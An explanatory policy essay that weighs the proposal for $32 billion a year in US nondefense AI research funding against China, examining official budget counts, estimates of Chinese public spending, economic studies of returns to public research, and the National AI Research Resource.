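# Should the United States greatly increase nondefense AI research funding to compete with China?

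## The $32 billion proposal and what the government spends now

Nondefense AI research funding is what the United States government spends on artificial intelligence research and development (R&D) outside the military. It pays for basic research, applied research and experimental development, mostly through civilian agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports university science, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which support medical research, and the Department of Energy. It does not cover finished AI products that agencies buy. Technology companies spend far more on AI. Around 2020, several advisory bodies and think tanks began urging Congress to increase the funding many times over, often citing China as a reason.

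The largest of these proposals came in March 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which asked for $32 billion a year by fiscal year (FY) 2026, up from about $1 billion. (Federal fiscal years start in October, so FY2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.) Congress had created the commission in 2018 to study AI as a national security issue (Peterson 2021, *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative*). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several of the 15 commissioners worked for large AI companies.

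The $32 billion figure was high even compared with other proposals of the time. White House science advisers had called for $10 billion by 2030, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had called for $25 billion by 2025, as VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding* reported in 2020. In early 2020, a year before its $32 billion proposal, the commission (NSCAI) had recommended doubling funding only once.

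### The commission's argument

The case for the $32 billion proposal depends on three premises: the government underfunds civilian AI research, China threatens the American lead, and public money would strengthen the US position where private money will not.

NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the blueprint for the funding plan, cited professors and graduate students leaving universities for industry, too few specialists trained in the United States, and technical and ethical standards that lagged behind the technology. These are signs of a labor shortage at least as much as a funding shortage. A professor who leaves for a company salary may not stay for a larger grant, although the commission did propose fellowships to keep such people in academia.

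NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China already a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. Much of the third premise also comes from their letter, where they wrote that computing power and data were becoming so expensive that only a few big companies and powerful states might be able to make the biggest breakthroughs. The blueprint added a list of research areas that companies might neglect, including the testing of AI systems.

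Some of the premises could be true while others are false. Civilian AI research could be underfunded even if China had no AI industry, and China could be catching up for reasons that American research grants would not affect. A large increase is justified *as a response to China* only if all three premises are true and the underfunded research is the kind that affects the US position against China.

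### What the $32 billion consisted of

In NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, proposed funding doubles each year, from $2 billion in FY2022 to $32 billion in FY2026. The five-year total is $62 billion, with more than half of it in the last year.

The blueprint's text does not quite match the table. In the text, the commission asks Congress to double spending every year from a baseline of $1 billion in FY2020, which would bring it to $64 billion by FY2026, twice the target. Spending would reach $32 billion that year only if the $1 billion baseline were for FY2021, and the commission noted that the Trump administration had already proposed $1.5 billion for FY2021. The table is the better guide to what the commission wanted, since its last step matches the $32 billion in the text. A note under the table describes all its figures as initial estimates.

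The main new institution would be a National Technology Foundation, an independent agency alongside NSF. While NSF mostly funds science, the Foundation would fund the expensive stage between a laboratory result and a product, through grants, prize competitions, shared test facilities and a unit modeled on the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its budget would rise from $1 billion in FY2022 to $5 billion, $10 billion, $15 billion and then $20 billion a year.

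The $20 billion and the $32 billion partly overlap. The commission listed the Foundation among the agencies that would receive the AI money, but AI was only one of eight fields on the Foundation's suggested list, which also included biotechnology and quantum computing. In FY2023 and FY2024, the Foundation's planned budget exceeded the total proposed for AI, so some of it had to be for other fields. The commission did not say how much of the Foundation's budget would go to AI, so the combined cost in FY2026 lies between $32 billion and $52 billion.

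The other programs were far smaller:

- Thirty more National AI Research Institutes, which are university-led groups that NSF had begun funding in 2020. With seven in place and about eight on the way, this would have tripled the network, at a cost of $600 million, or $4 million per institute per year over five years.
- An AI Innovator Award giving up to 100 researchers about $5.5 million each over five years to pursue their own ideas, at around $125 million a year.
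- A team award for interdisciplinary projects, growing from $50 million to $250 million a year.
- More fellowships and scholarships for students and faculty, for which the blueprint asked for "significant funds" without a figure.

Excluding the Foundation, the AI programs that the commission priced total well under $1 billion in FY2026. The commission left agencies to specify the rest. That is normal for a proposal at this stage, but it means the $32 billion came from a growth rate rather than a costed list of needed research.

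The commission also wanted federal R&D of every kind to reach at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), which it thought would take about $15 billion more each year for five years. The AI increase would have taken roughly two-fifths of that. SCSP (2024), the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, noted that government R&D funding had fallen as a share of GDP for six decades. Schmidt and Work also spoke of a $40 billion "modest down payment" on AI research, which presumably combines the civilian $32 billion with the $8 billion a year the commission sought for military AI research. They compared it with the $10 billion that Congress committed to the interstate highways in 1956, worth about $96 billion in 2021.

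Biomedical research is a more useful comparison for judging the size of the proposal. The commission observed in its draft that the increase would bring AI close to federal spending on biomedical research, according to MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*. NIH, which pays for most of that research, had a budget of a little over $40 billion in FY2021, so the government already funds one civilian research field on the scale the commission had in mind. The comparison does not show that AI research needs as much, though, and it is little help in judging the speed of the increase. NIH reached its size over many decades, and its best-known burst of growth, from FY1998 to FY2003, was one doubling in five years, while the commission was asking for five doublings in the same length of time.

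### Requests, authorizations and appropriations

Much of the confusion about federal AI spending comes from mixing up three stages of the budget. A *budget request* is what the president asks Congress to provide. An *authorization* is a law that sets up a program and recommends or permits a level of funding, but does not provide the money. An *appropriation* is a law that provides the money.

The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress enacted two months before the commission reported, authorized $868 million for AI at NSF in FY2021, rising to $1.06 billion in FY2025. It authorized smaller amounts for the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Agency requests, authorizations and appropriations often differ, but Peterson noted that the FY2021 appropriations law allowed NSF to spend up to the authorized amount on AI, which was also what the agency had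 requested. The act's FY2025 levels for the three agencies total about $1.4 billion, compared with the $16 billion that the commission wanted across the government that year.

### How the official count works

Most appropriations go into broad accounts, and agencies decide afterwards how much of each to spend on AI. The National Science and Technology Council, a White House body, adds up these amounts in an annual budget supplement covering the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), through which agencies coordinate their computing research. NITRD began reporting AI separately with the FY2020 budget request, after Executive Order 13859 required a standard way of accounting for it.

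The count has two parts. *Core* funding goes to programs that are mainly about AI, such as work on machine learning or general methods of machine vision. *Cross-cutting* funding is the AI share of programs that are mainly about something else, such as robotics, cybersecurity or the management of large datasets. A robotics program appears in full under robotics, and the agency reports separately how much of it counts as AI. That share is a matter of judgment, and these judgments greatly affect the total because cross-cutting funding makes up 44% of it in FY2025. NIH alone reports more than half of the cross-cutting funding.

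The most recent edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026), came out in May 2026. For FY2024 it lists $2,237.0 million in core funding and $1,674.3 million in cross-cutting funding, about $3.9 billion in total. For FY2025 it lists $2,357.4 million and $1,833.9 million, about $4.2 billion in total. The FY2024 figures are "actual", meaning the final legal authority to commit money. The FY2025 figures are estimates based on enacted appropriations.

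NITRD describes this series as nondefense, but the tables include DARPA and the rest of the Pentagon (now called the Department of War). In FY2025, DARPA accounts for $323.9 million and the Pentagon's other offices for $530.6 million. Without them, the total is $3,336.8 million for FY2025 and $3,105.7 million for FY2024.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is hard to classify as civilian or military because it looks after the country's nuclear weapons but belongs to the civilian Department of Energy. Excluding its $85.5 million as well lowers the FY2025 total to $3,251.3 million. Not all of the $85.5 million is for weapons. In its FY2025 request, the agency sought $30 million more for its nonproliferation office to start building computing systems for probing commercial and open-source AI models for security dangers. One can reasonably count NNSA as civilian or military,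 and the choice changes the total by less than 3%.

### The $3.3 billion that was a request

The president requested about $2.6 billion for nondefense AI R&D in FY2025. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) puts the full AI R&D request at $3,316.1 million, including $676.1 million for the Pentagon and DARPA. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), used that full request when it stated that the government invested roughly $3.3 billion in nondefense AI R&D that year, and compared the figure with the commission's $16 billion.

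CSIS's figure is close to the $3.3 billion above only because two errors happened to cancel out. CSIS mistook a funding request for actual spending, and a total that included defense for one that didn't. Its main comparison still holds. In FY2025, nondefense AI research received about a fifth of what the commission had planned, and even with the Pentagon's spending included, the total was only about a quarter of that amount.

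The table compares the commission's schedule with the official count, in billions of dollars. The FY2022 and FY2023 figures come from earlier editions of the count and exclude supplemental funds, which Congress provided outside the regular appropriations.

| Fiscal year | NSCAI schedule | Official count | Without Pentagon and DARPA | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 2.9 | not broken out | actual |
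| 2023 | 4 | 3.1 | 2.5 | actual |
| 2024 | 8 | 3.9 | 3.1 | actual |
| 2025 | 16 | 4.2 | 3.3 | estimated |
| 2026 | 32 | 2.8 | 2.2 | request only |

In the first row, the $2.9 billion that NITRD reported for FY2022 exceeds the commission's target, partly because the official count includes the military. The commission's $1 billion baseline may also have been too low or too narrow. The commission described it as money spent in FY2020, while VentureBeat reported that agencies had *requested* nearly $1 billion for that year. Nondefense funding seems to have grown about threefold since then, so the government has not ignored the field. Spending falls short of the later targets because the commission's schedule grows exponentially, unlike real budgets.

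### Why the FY2024 figure jumped

The November 2024 edition put the FY2024 total at $2,977.5 million, plus $35.7 million in supplemental funds. The May 2026 edition puts it at $3,911.3 million, including supplemental funds. The council did not explain the increase of almost $900 million. It said that agencies tend to spend more than they request in priority areas, but the earlier FY2024 figure already reflected enacted appropriations rather than requests.

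The agency figures partly explain the increase. Energy, NSF and NIH account for about 70% of it, and Energy's AI total (without NNSA) more than doubled, from $183 million to $408 million. Some funding also appears under different years in the two editions. A $47.5 million supplement for the Food and Drug Administration is listed under FY2023 in the earlier edition and FY2024 in the later one.

NIH's core AI funding for FY2024 barely changed between the editions, and its whole computing research budget grew by only 3%, yet its AI total rose by $210 million. Most of the increase came from research on large datasets, about 30% of which NIH counted as AI in the first edition and about 40% in the second. Perhaps its staff reviewed the grants again and found more AI in them, which would be unsurprising for 2024, or perhaps they changed their rule of thumb for estimating the share.

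Relabeling of this kind, or money moved from other computing research, must also explain some of the government-wide rise. With supplemental funds included throughout, the AI count for FY2024 grew by about $900 million between editions, while the entire computing research budget, which includes AI, grew by about $670 million.

Measuring growth within a single edition is therefore safer. According to the May 2026 figures, nondefense AI funding rose about 7% from FY2024 to FY2025, but the commission had wanted it to double that year.

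## Whether competition with China is a good reason to spend more

Advocates of the $32 billion plan often don't distinguish between three claims that each need their own evidence: that China's government outspends the US government on AI research, that China is catching up in AI, and that more public research in the US would change the outcome.

### What China's government spent in 2018

Much of the early alarm came from a July 2018 estimate by VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish a method or say that she meant research or government money. Commentators repeated the $70 billion as public research spending, and MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that the figure had helped spread the belief in Washington that the United States was badly losing an AI arms race.

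In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated how much the Chinese government spent on AI research in 2018. China's Ministry of Finance reports total government spending on research, but not how much of it goes to AI. So they took two large funding programs with readable project descriptions, estimated AI's share of each, and applied those shares to the ministry's totals.

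The estimate for basic research is based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work. AI received 3.1% of the grant money according to a keyword search, and 1.2% according to the foundation's own statistics, or 3.2% with automation included. The estimate for applied research and experimental development is based on 594 sub-projects in 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs. Only 22 of these passed a strict test, such as an explicit mention of AI or neural networks, while 85 passed a looser one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. Weighted by funding, the matches made up 3% to 13% of the total. The top of that range was then lowered to 10% because many of the looser matches probably involved building hardware.

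The civilian estimate then follows by multiplication:

- Basic research: 64.9 billion yuan (RMB) at 1% to 3% gives roughly 0.65 to 2 billion yuan.
- Applied research and experimental development: 371.8 billion yuan at 3% to 10% gives roughly 11 to 37 billion yuan.
- Together, about 11.7 to 39 billion yuan, or $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

The military estimate is much rougher. The ministry's total for science and technology included 308.8 billion yuan that it did not itemize. The military spent at most about $2.7 billion on AI research if all of that money was military, 60% of it went to research, and up to 10% of the research was AI.

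Acharya and Arnold had low to moderate confidence that the overall total was a few billion dollars, and moderate to high confidence that it was not tens of billions. They asked readers not to cite the component figures on their own, because they had calculated them only to estimate the total's order of magnitude. It is also doubtful that China was about to spend $70 billion a year on public AI research, since the ministry itemized only $63.3 billion of research and development for all fields combined in 2018.

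It is harder to say whether China was *ahead*. Acharya and Arnold concluded that China's total was of the same order as US plans for FY2020, which came to nearly $1 billion for nondefense AI research and about $4 billion at the Pentagon. But even the low end of their range for China's civilian spending is above $1 billion, so China may well have been spending more on the kind of research that the commission later wanted to expand. This inference depends on the component figures that they warned about, and the Chinese figures include local governments while the American ones cover just federal spending, so it is only a possibility, though one worth taking seriously.

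### A narrower definition gives a smaller number

Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) reached a lower figure in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. They counted only projects that fit the US government's definition of core AI research, which excludes robotics, for example. They identified $138 million in Chinese nondefense AI research spending in 2018 that was at least partly comparable to US spending.

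The two studies' estimates differ mostly because they define AI differently. In the National Key R&D Programs, Colvin and colleagues examined about 50% more spending than CSET had, but classed only 0.7% of it as AI, compared with CSET's 3% to 13%.

Colvin and colleagues' figure of $138 million is a lower bound and a poor guide to the national total. The two programs that publish enough detail for a full analysis make up only about 10% of the $60 billion that China's central and local governments spent on nondefense research that year. If 1% of the $60 billion had gone to AI, the total would have been $600 million, close to the $654 million that the US government counted as core AI funding for FY2020. Colvin and colleagues advise against that kind of extrapolation because they chose programs that they already knew included AI research. They think nobody could credibly compare the two countries'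 totals.

### More recent evidence on Chinese public money

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap*, published by the security company Recorded Future in May 2025, estimates with low confidence that China's central government spends several billion dollars a year on AI research. That is roughly equal to, and probably a little less than, what the US government spends on AI research outside the military. The company used a US figure of $2.8 billion for FY2025, which the official count has since raised to about $3.3 billion. Chinese funding seems to have fallen in the early 2020s in the programs the company could follow, but the company lacked data from other programs.

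China's public money is larger outside research budgets, especially in *guidance funds*, which are state-backed venture funds. A central or local government puts in some capital, raises more from state-owned companies, banks and private investors, and buys stakes in firms. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced this money to individual companies. Recorded Future used the paper's data to calculate that an average of $16.7 billion a year went to AI firms between 2013 and 2023, but warned that the study counted AI firms very broadly. It judged that total government-led AI investment is probably higher in China than in the United States, mainly because of these funds.

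Buying shares in a company is not the same as paying for research, however. Acharya and Arnold argued that anyone who counts Chinese guidance funds should also count American venture capital. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times the Chinese figure, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The index cautions that private investment data probably understates Chinese spending because of the guidance funds, The Next Web (2026) reports. Even with the full $16.7 billion added, China's total would be only about a tenth of the US total.

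The announced sizes of these funds are also misleading. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* reports 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in guidance funds of all kinds, but this is committed capital, some of which investors may never pay in. China launched a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in January 2025 and a broader venture fund of 100 billion yuan less than a year later. Both will spend their money over many years. Luong's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) described corruption, waste and regions that set up AI funds despite having few AI companies.

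The funds do achieve some results. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the Beraja study, reports that government funds backed firms with weaker software output than those private investors backed, and that these firms then grew faster. Private investors often invested after the state did. It is unclear whether the returns justify the cost. Wang thinks the system wastes capital but also builds industries that can compete abroad, as it did with electric vehicles.

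Chinese governments also spend heavily on computing. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes how many cities and provinces give companies vouchers to help pay for computing time or access to AI models. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reported a Bank of America forecast of $56 billion in Chinese government AI capital spending for 2025, and press reports in June 2026 described a plan for 2 trillion yuan of data centers over five years. Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had projected this total 18 months earlier and that it comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026 alone. Most of this spending is on construction and equipment, which neither country would count as AI research. Stanford HAI counts 85 large AI computing clusters with public ownership or backing in China and 41 in North America, but the count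 doesn't reflect how powerful they are.

Across all fields, research spending is growing faster in China than in the United States. Caixin's *China Poised to Overtake U.S. as Top Public Science Funder* (2026) covers a Nature Index analysis in which Chinese government research spending rose by about 90% from 2013 to 2023, to $133 billion, while US government spending rose by about 12%, to $155 billion. China could take the lead in 2028 or 2029. With company research included, China already spent more in 2024, $1.028 trillion compared with $1.009 trillion for the United States, according to OECD figures cited by AAU, an association of American research universities.

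Both comparisons adjust for differences in prices. This adjustment is reasonable for salaries, since CSIS's *Competing with China's Public R&D Model* cites an estimate that Chinese companies can employ more than twice as many researchers for the same money. It is less reasonable for advanced chips, which Chinese laboratories cannot buy at a discount. The totals also do not list AI spending separately.

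China's government plausibly outspends the US government through guidance funds and may soon do so on public science as a whole, but there is no good evidence that it does so on AI research. Competition with China is also a poor basis for the $32 billion figure. None of these estimates of China's public spending on AI research comes near that amount, so matching China would require a much smaller increase, or possibly none.

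### How far behind Chinese models are

There is much better evidence that China is catching up. Recorded Future put Chinese generative models three to six months behind American ones in May 2025. MeriTalk (2026), reporting on the Stanford index, says the top US model led by 2.7% as of March 2026 and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. That percentage comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. It measures user preference, and a small gap there could hide a larger one on long or difficult tasks. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American and the best Chinese models are some months behind.

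Chinese models have done even better on usage. Wang reports that in February 2026 they processed more text than American models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A month later they accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models that anyone can download.

Chinese companies got this close with far less computing power. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, attributes China's shortage of computing power to American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on exports of chipmaking equipment, and credits Chinese firms with innovations that work around the shortage. Government help probably matters too. *China's evolving industrial policy for AI*, by Chan, Smith and colleagues, forecasts that state support for research, talent,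 subsidized computing and applications will speed up China's progress. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the catching up so far is due to public money.

These facts weaken the case for simply trying to outspend China. If companies with a small fraction of the leaders' capital can stay within months of them, spending more is not an obvious way to widen the gap. An extra $30 billion would also be only about 4% of what the American cloud companies are investing this year, so it would have to pay for something they do not already do.

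### Whether American research would change the outcome

In September 2024, SCSP made the fullest case for spending more to compete with China. It argued that the country that masters the next forms of AI will gain a lasting advantage in inventing and adopting every other technology. American companies such as OpenAI and Google lead for now because they can afford the research. China's government is trying to close the gap by raising research spending, subsidizing computing and giving companies data. SCSP concluded that the private sector alone could not guarantee the American lead, and it renewed the call for $32 billion a year, which it described as a spending goal and not an end in itself.

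SCSP wanted the increase to go mainly to five organizations, including NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy, for existing programs that work, research that companies neglect, and ambitious national projects. Its example of a national project was a permanent system for detecting biological threats and producing vaccines quickly. That system may be an excellent use of public money, but its value would be almost the same if China had no AI industry.

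The history that SCSP cites also supports both sides. In the 1980s NSF funded early work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and developers later used the technique to build chatbots like ChatGPT. This is good evidence that public research can matter enormously. But the benefits took decades to arrive, while the present gap is a matter of months, and the knowledge did not stay in the United States. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train R1, the model whose release in January 2025 preceded a $593 billion fall in the market value of the American chipmaker Nvidia. SCSP asks for safeguards against rivals exploiting federally funded research, but safeguards strict enough to keep basic findings out of China would probably also keep them from many American researchers.

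Training researchers is a better argument for spending more, because people are harder to copy than papers. Recorded Future attributes the American advantage in AI talent largely to immigration and elite universities, and has warned that cuts to public science and action against international students could undermine the US lead. According to CSIS, China was on track to graduate nearly twice as many doctoral students in science and engineering each year as the United States. Research grants pay for many graduate students, some of whom later work for American AI companies. This argument supports the commission's fellowships and university awards, which were among the smaller parts of its plan, more than it supports the plan's total spending. Training would also help slowly, and only if the graduates could stay in the country.

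Even a clear research lead might not determine who benefits from AI. Recorded Future expects AI's spread through the economy to matter more than invention, and it could not tell which country was ahead in adoption. If Recorded Future is right, research grants would support the less important of the two, except where they help other fields use AI.

### Objections to the race framing

Some critics think that talk of an AI race is itself harmful. A 2019 MIT Technology Review article reported experts' warnings that such talk could lead the United States to spend too much on military AI and too little on fundamental research, impose export controls that hurt American companies, and restrict the international collaboration behind major advances. These experts did not object to civilian research funding and, if anything, feared that the race would reduce it.

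Events since then give more weight to a different worry, that the race favors large companies and weakens regulation. In *The Big AI State*, a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, Chen (2026) describes an administration that pursues "unchallenged global technological dominance" through massive government projects, supported by both geopolitical and commercial interests. To get data centers built, the administration has told agencies to weaken environmental protections and permitting rules, and it has tried to block state and local regulation of AI. According to Stanford HAI's summary, a December 2025 executive order cited American competitiveness as one reason for acting against state AI laws, created a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold federal money from states.

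Chen's complaint is about deregulation and state support for industry, so it is not a direct argument against research grants. But it suggests that arguments about China are at least as useful to companies seeking fewer rules as to universities seeking more money. The commission also includes members from large AI companies, which gives critics another reason to ask who benefits.

Competition can also escalate as each country reacts to the other. Wang writes that American attempts to curb China's AI industry accelerated Chinese government spending, and that the 60 billion yuan AI fund appeared days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Recorded Future agrees that the controls pushed China to fund its chip industry faster, and it thinks Chinese advances, real or speculative, are driving up American AI funding. It compares the mood to the Cold War "missile gap", when American leaders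 overestimated Soviet missile forces until they saw satellite photographs. But the best-documented provocation here is export controls. Publishing more university research might provoke Beijing much less, and a critic who fears escalation could reasonably prefer it to other ways of competing.

The main reply to these critics is that the rivalry is real. China's government declared in 2017 that it wanted the country to be the world's primary AI innovation center by 2030, and its companies have since come within months of the American leaders. A government can take that seriously without exaggerating it. Luong's first recommendation to Congress's commission was for accurate, evidence-based assessments of China's technological power, and the $70 billion figure was not one. Similarly, Recorded Future compares present fears to the missile gap but still considers cuts to American public science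 a mistake.

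## What public money can do when companies spend far more

Sceptics first point to how much more companies spend. US private investment in AI grew from about $109 billion in 2024 to $285.9 billion in 2025. The increase alone was more than five times the $32 billion a year that NSCAI wanted the government to spend. Much of the private money pays for buildings and chips rather than research, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But if only a tenth of the $760 billion that the largest cloud companies are investing in 2026 went to research, that would still be more than twice NSCAI's target.

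Companies also build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Schmidt and Work expected this and treated it as a reason for the government to spend more. A sceptic can instead conclude that $32 billion divided among many agencies and universities would not be enough to build frontier models, which American companies already do.

More grants could also make research more expensive without producing much more of it. Goolsbee (1998) pointed out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes to salaries and that higher pay does little to increase the supply of researchers. When the government funds more research, part of the money therefore raises the wages of people who were already doing it. Goolsbee found this effect in US survey data on scientists' pay, especially for physicists and aeronautical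 engineers, and estimated that studies that ignore it may overstate the benefits of research funding by 30% to 50%. Companies without federal grants have to pay the higher wages too, so they can afford less research of their own, which economists call crowding out.

AI looks especially vulnerable to this problem. NSCAI itself called top AI talent "a scarce commodity", and it wanted to double spending every year even though a doctorate takes about five years. A slower increase would give universities time to train more people, and less of the money would go to higher wages.

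A more recent study, *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023), casts doubt on how much companies benefit from public science. It used changes in federal research budgets that came from the political makeup of congressional subcommittees, and so could hardly have been caused by companies' own research plans. Established companies, which do more than three-quarters of business research, benefited from university-trained scientists. Abstract findings had little or no effect on them, and university inventions led them to do less research, perhaps because startups were using those inventions to compete with them. This hurts the established companies but not necessarily the country, which also benefits from the startups' work.

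Chinese companies can also read whatever American universities publish. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024), an economics blog post about the Arora study, suggests that reading research is often not enough to make use of it. The chef Thomas Keller published the recipes from his restaurant, and the restaurant stayed in business because much of the knowledge remained with the people who cooked there. If AI research is similar, Chinese companies gain less from American papers than sceptics fear, but American companies gain less from them too. That would strengthen the case for spending on training researchers.

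### Whether public research draws in private research

Supporters reply that public and private research are complements. CSIS argues that more public research leads to more private research, because government money pays for early ideas that companies then develop into products. Its examples, which include the first AI program in the 1950s and the first chatbot in the 1960s, show that public money mattered when few companies had a reason to pay for AI. It is harder to tell from history whether more public money would have the same effect today.

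In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested how public research funding affects companies' own research spending, using data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies. Because governments may fund industries that were about to do more research anyway, they used predicted changes in defense research, which depend less on an industry's commercial prospects. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, summarizes an earlier draft, in which each dollar of US defense research led companies to spend almost 52 cents more of their own money.

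That is a large effect, but the commission's plan was for civilian research. The best evidence on civilian research comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They classified every major postwar change in research appropriations at five federal agencies to find those that nobody had anticipated and that economic conditions did not explain. They then estimated what happened to the economy over the following 15 years, using data from 1948 to 2021.

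Each extra federal dollar of civilian research capital drew in at most 20 cents of private research capital, the accumulated value of companies' past research. Defense research drew in more, up to 85 cents after about five years, but this increase later turned into a decrease of up to 88 cents. The effect that Moretti and colleagues found may therefore not last in the United States.

The effect on productivity was much more impressive. When an increase in civilian appropriations raised the government's research capital by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. Some of that gain came from schools, roads and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in the same years. After excluding that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that civilian research returned 140% to 210%.

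A rough calculation shows how the return can be so high. The government's civilian research capital averaged 3.9% of GDP, so a 1% increase was worth about 0.039% of GDP. That increase raised business output by an estimated 0.06%. If one treats business output as roughly equal to GDP, each extra dollar of research capital produced about $1.50 of output a year.

These results also counter part of Goolsbee's objection. The numbers of researchers, science and engineering doctorates, and patents all rose after the funding increases, so the money must have paid for more than higher wages. Even with his largest correction applied to the lowest estimate, the return would be above 90%.

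### How far the postwar record applies to AI

*Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, an article by the economist Matt Clancy, points out that broad studies like this have an advantage over studies of a single program, whose results may not be typical. But broad studies average over very different kinds of research. The largest increases in the Fieldhouse and Mertens data went to NASA, followed by NIH. Leaving out NASA gives a similar rise in productivity with much more uncertainty, and no separate estimate exists for AI or even for computing.

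AI also differs from most postwar science in who pays for research. Over the period Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, the government spent an average of 0.23% of GDP on basic research and the private sector spent 0.14%. When the government paid for a basic science project, there was a good chance nobody else would have. That is less likely in AI, where companies pay for a good deal of fundamental research.

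Another difficulty is that the productivity gains became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Spending itself hardly changed for the first year and a half after an appropriation and peaked after about six years. New research would come too late to affect the present gap with China. It could matter a great deal for the American economy in the late 2030s, though it is hard to predict what AI research will look like by then.

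The evidence is weakest for the largest part of the commission's plan, the proposed National Technology Foundation, whose work would have been closer to development than to basic science. Fieldhouse and Mertens found gains from civilian funding increases, which favored basic research, but no clear gains from defense funding increases, which went mostly to development. They suggest that this difference, along with military secrecy, may help explain the results.

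We also can't infer the return on a thirtyfold increase in one field from a high average return. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens later modeled the research increases that Congress authorized across many fields in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. They estimate that funding those increases in full would raise US productivity by 0.2% to 0.4% after seven years or more. That is a good reason to increase civilian research funding steadily, and AI could have a share of the increase, but it does not support any particular figure for AI, let alone $32 billion.

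### Ideas or computing power

The value of university grants depends partly on whether AI progress is limited by ideas or by computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, less than outsiders had tended to assume. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

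Supporters of more public funding can argue that if ideas for better algorithms drive most AI progress, a university group with a good idea could matter more than one would expect from its budget. Sceptics can answer that researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work, and that companies have most of it.

A simple model shows why the two are hard to separate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

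software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Under this formula, ten times as many researchers would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast with the same computing power, but ten times as fast with ten times the computing power. The exponents are rough, and the model describes a company's research rather than a university's, but using grants to hire many more researchers without giving them more computing power would probably still waste much of the money.

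The labor in the formula can be human or AI, which may become a bigger problem for supporters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Tadepalli, responding to that assessment, thinks the share is below half once one counts the company's additional computing power. On either estimate, companies with the best models and the most chips have an advantage that a few thousand more doctoral students would not remove.

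### A national computing resource for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is the main federal attempt to give researchers outside the big AI companies some of the resources those companies have. The National AI Initiative Act set up a task force to plan it. The program started in 2024 as a partnership between the government and companies, and it gives university researchers and small businesses access to federal and commercial computing power, software and data.

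The task force recommended $2.6 billion for NAIRR over six years, or about $430 million a year. As of FY2026, NAIRR receives about $30 million a year, according to *AI innovation* (deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, 2026), a brief from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. That is 7% of the recommended annual amount. If renting one AI chip costs $2 an hour, $30 million would rent about 1,700 chips year-round for the entire country, and $430 million would pay for about 25,000.

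Academic researchers clearly lack computing power. deBlanc-Knowles and Pan quote a Stanford report that found academics with any AI chips typically have one to eight, while researchers in industry may have thousands. The present NAIRR budget would therefore buy about as much computing as one well-equipped industrial team may use. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show how much more academics would discover with more chips. The brief predicts gains in areas without an obvious commercial use, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and in training people whom companies later hire.

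One objection to NAIRR is that it would give public money to the large cloud companies whose dominance it is supposed to offset. Any part of the budget spent on commercial cloud services would do that, but even the full plan would come to less than 0.1% of what the largest of these companies are investing this year.

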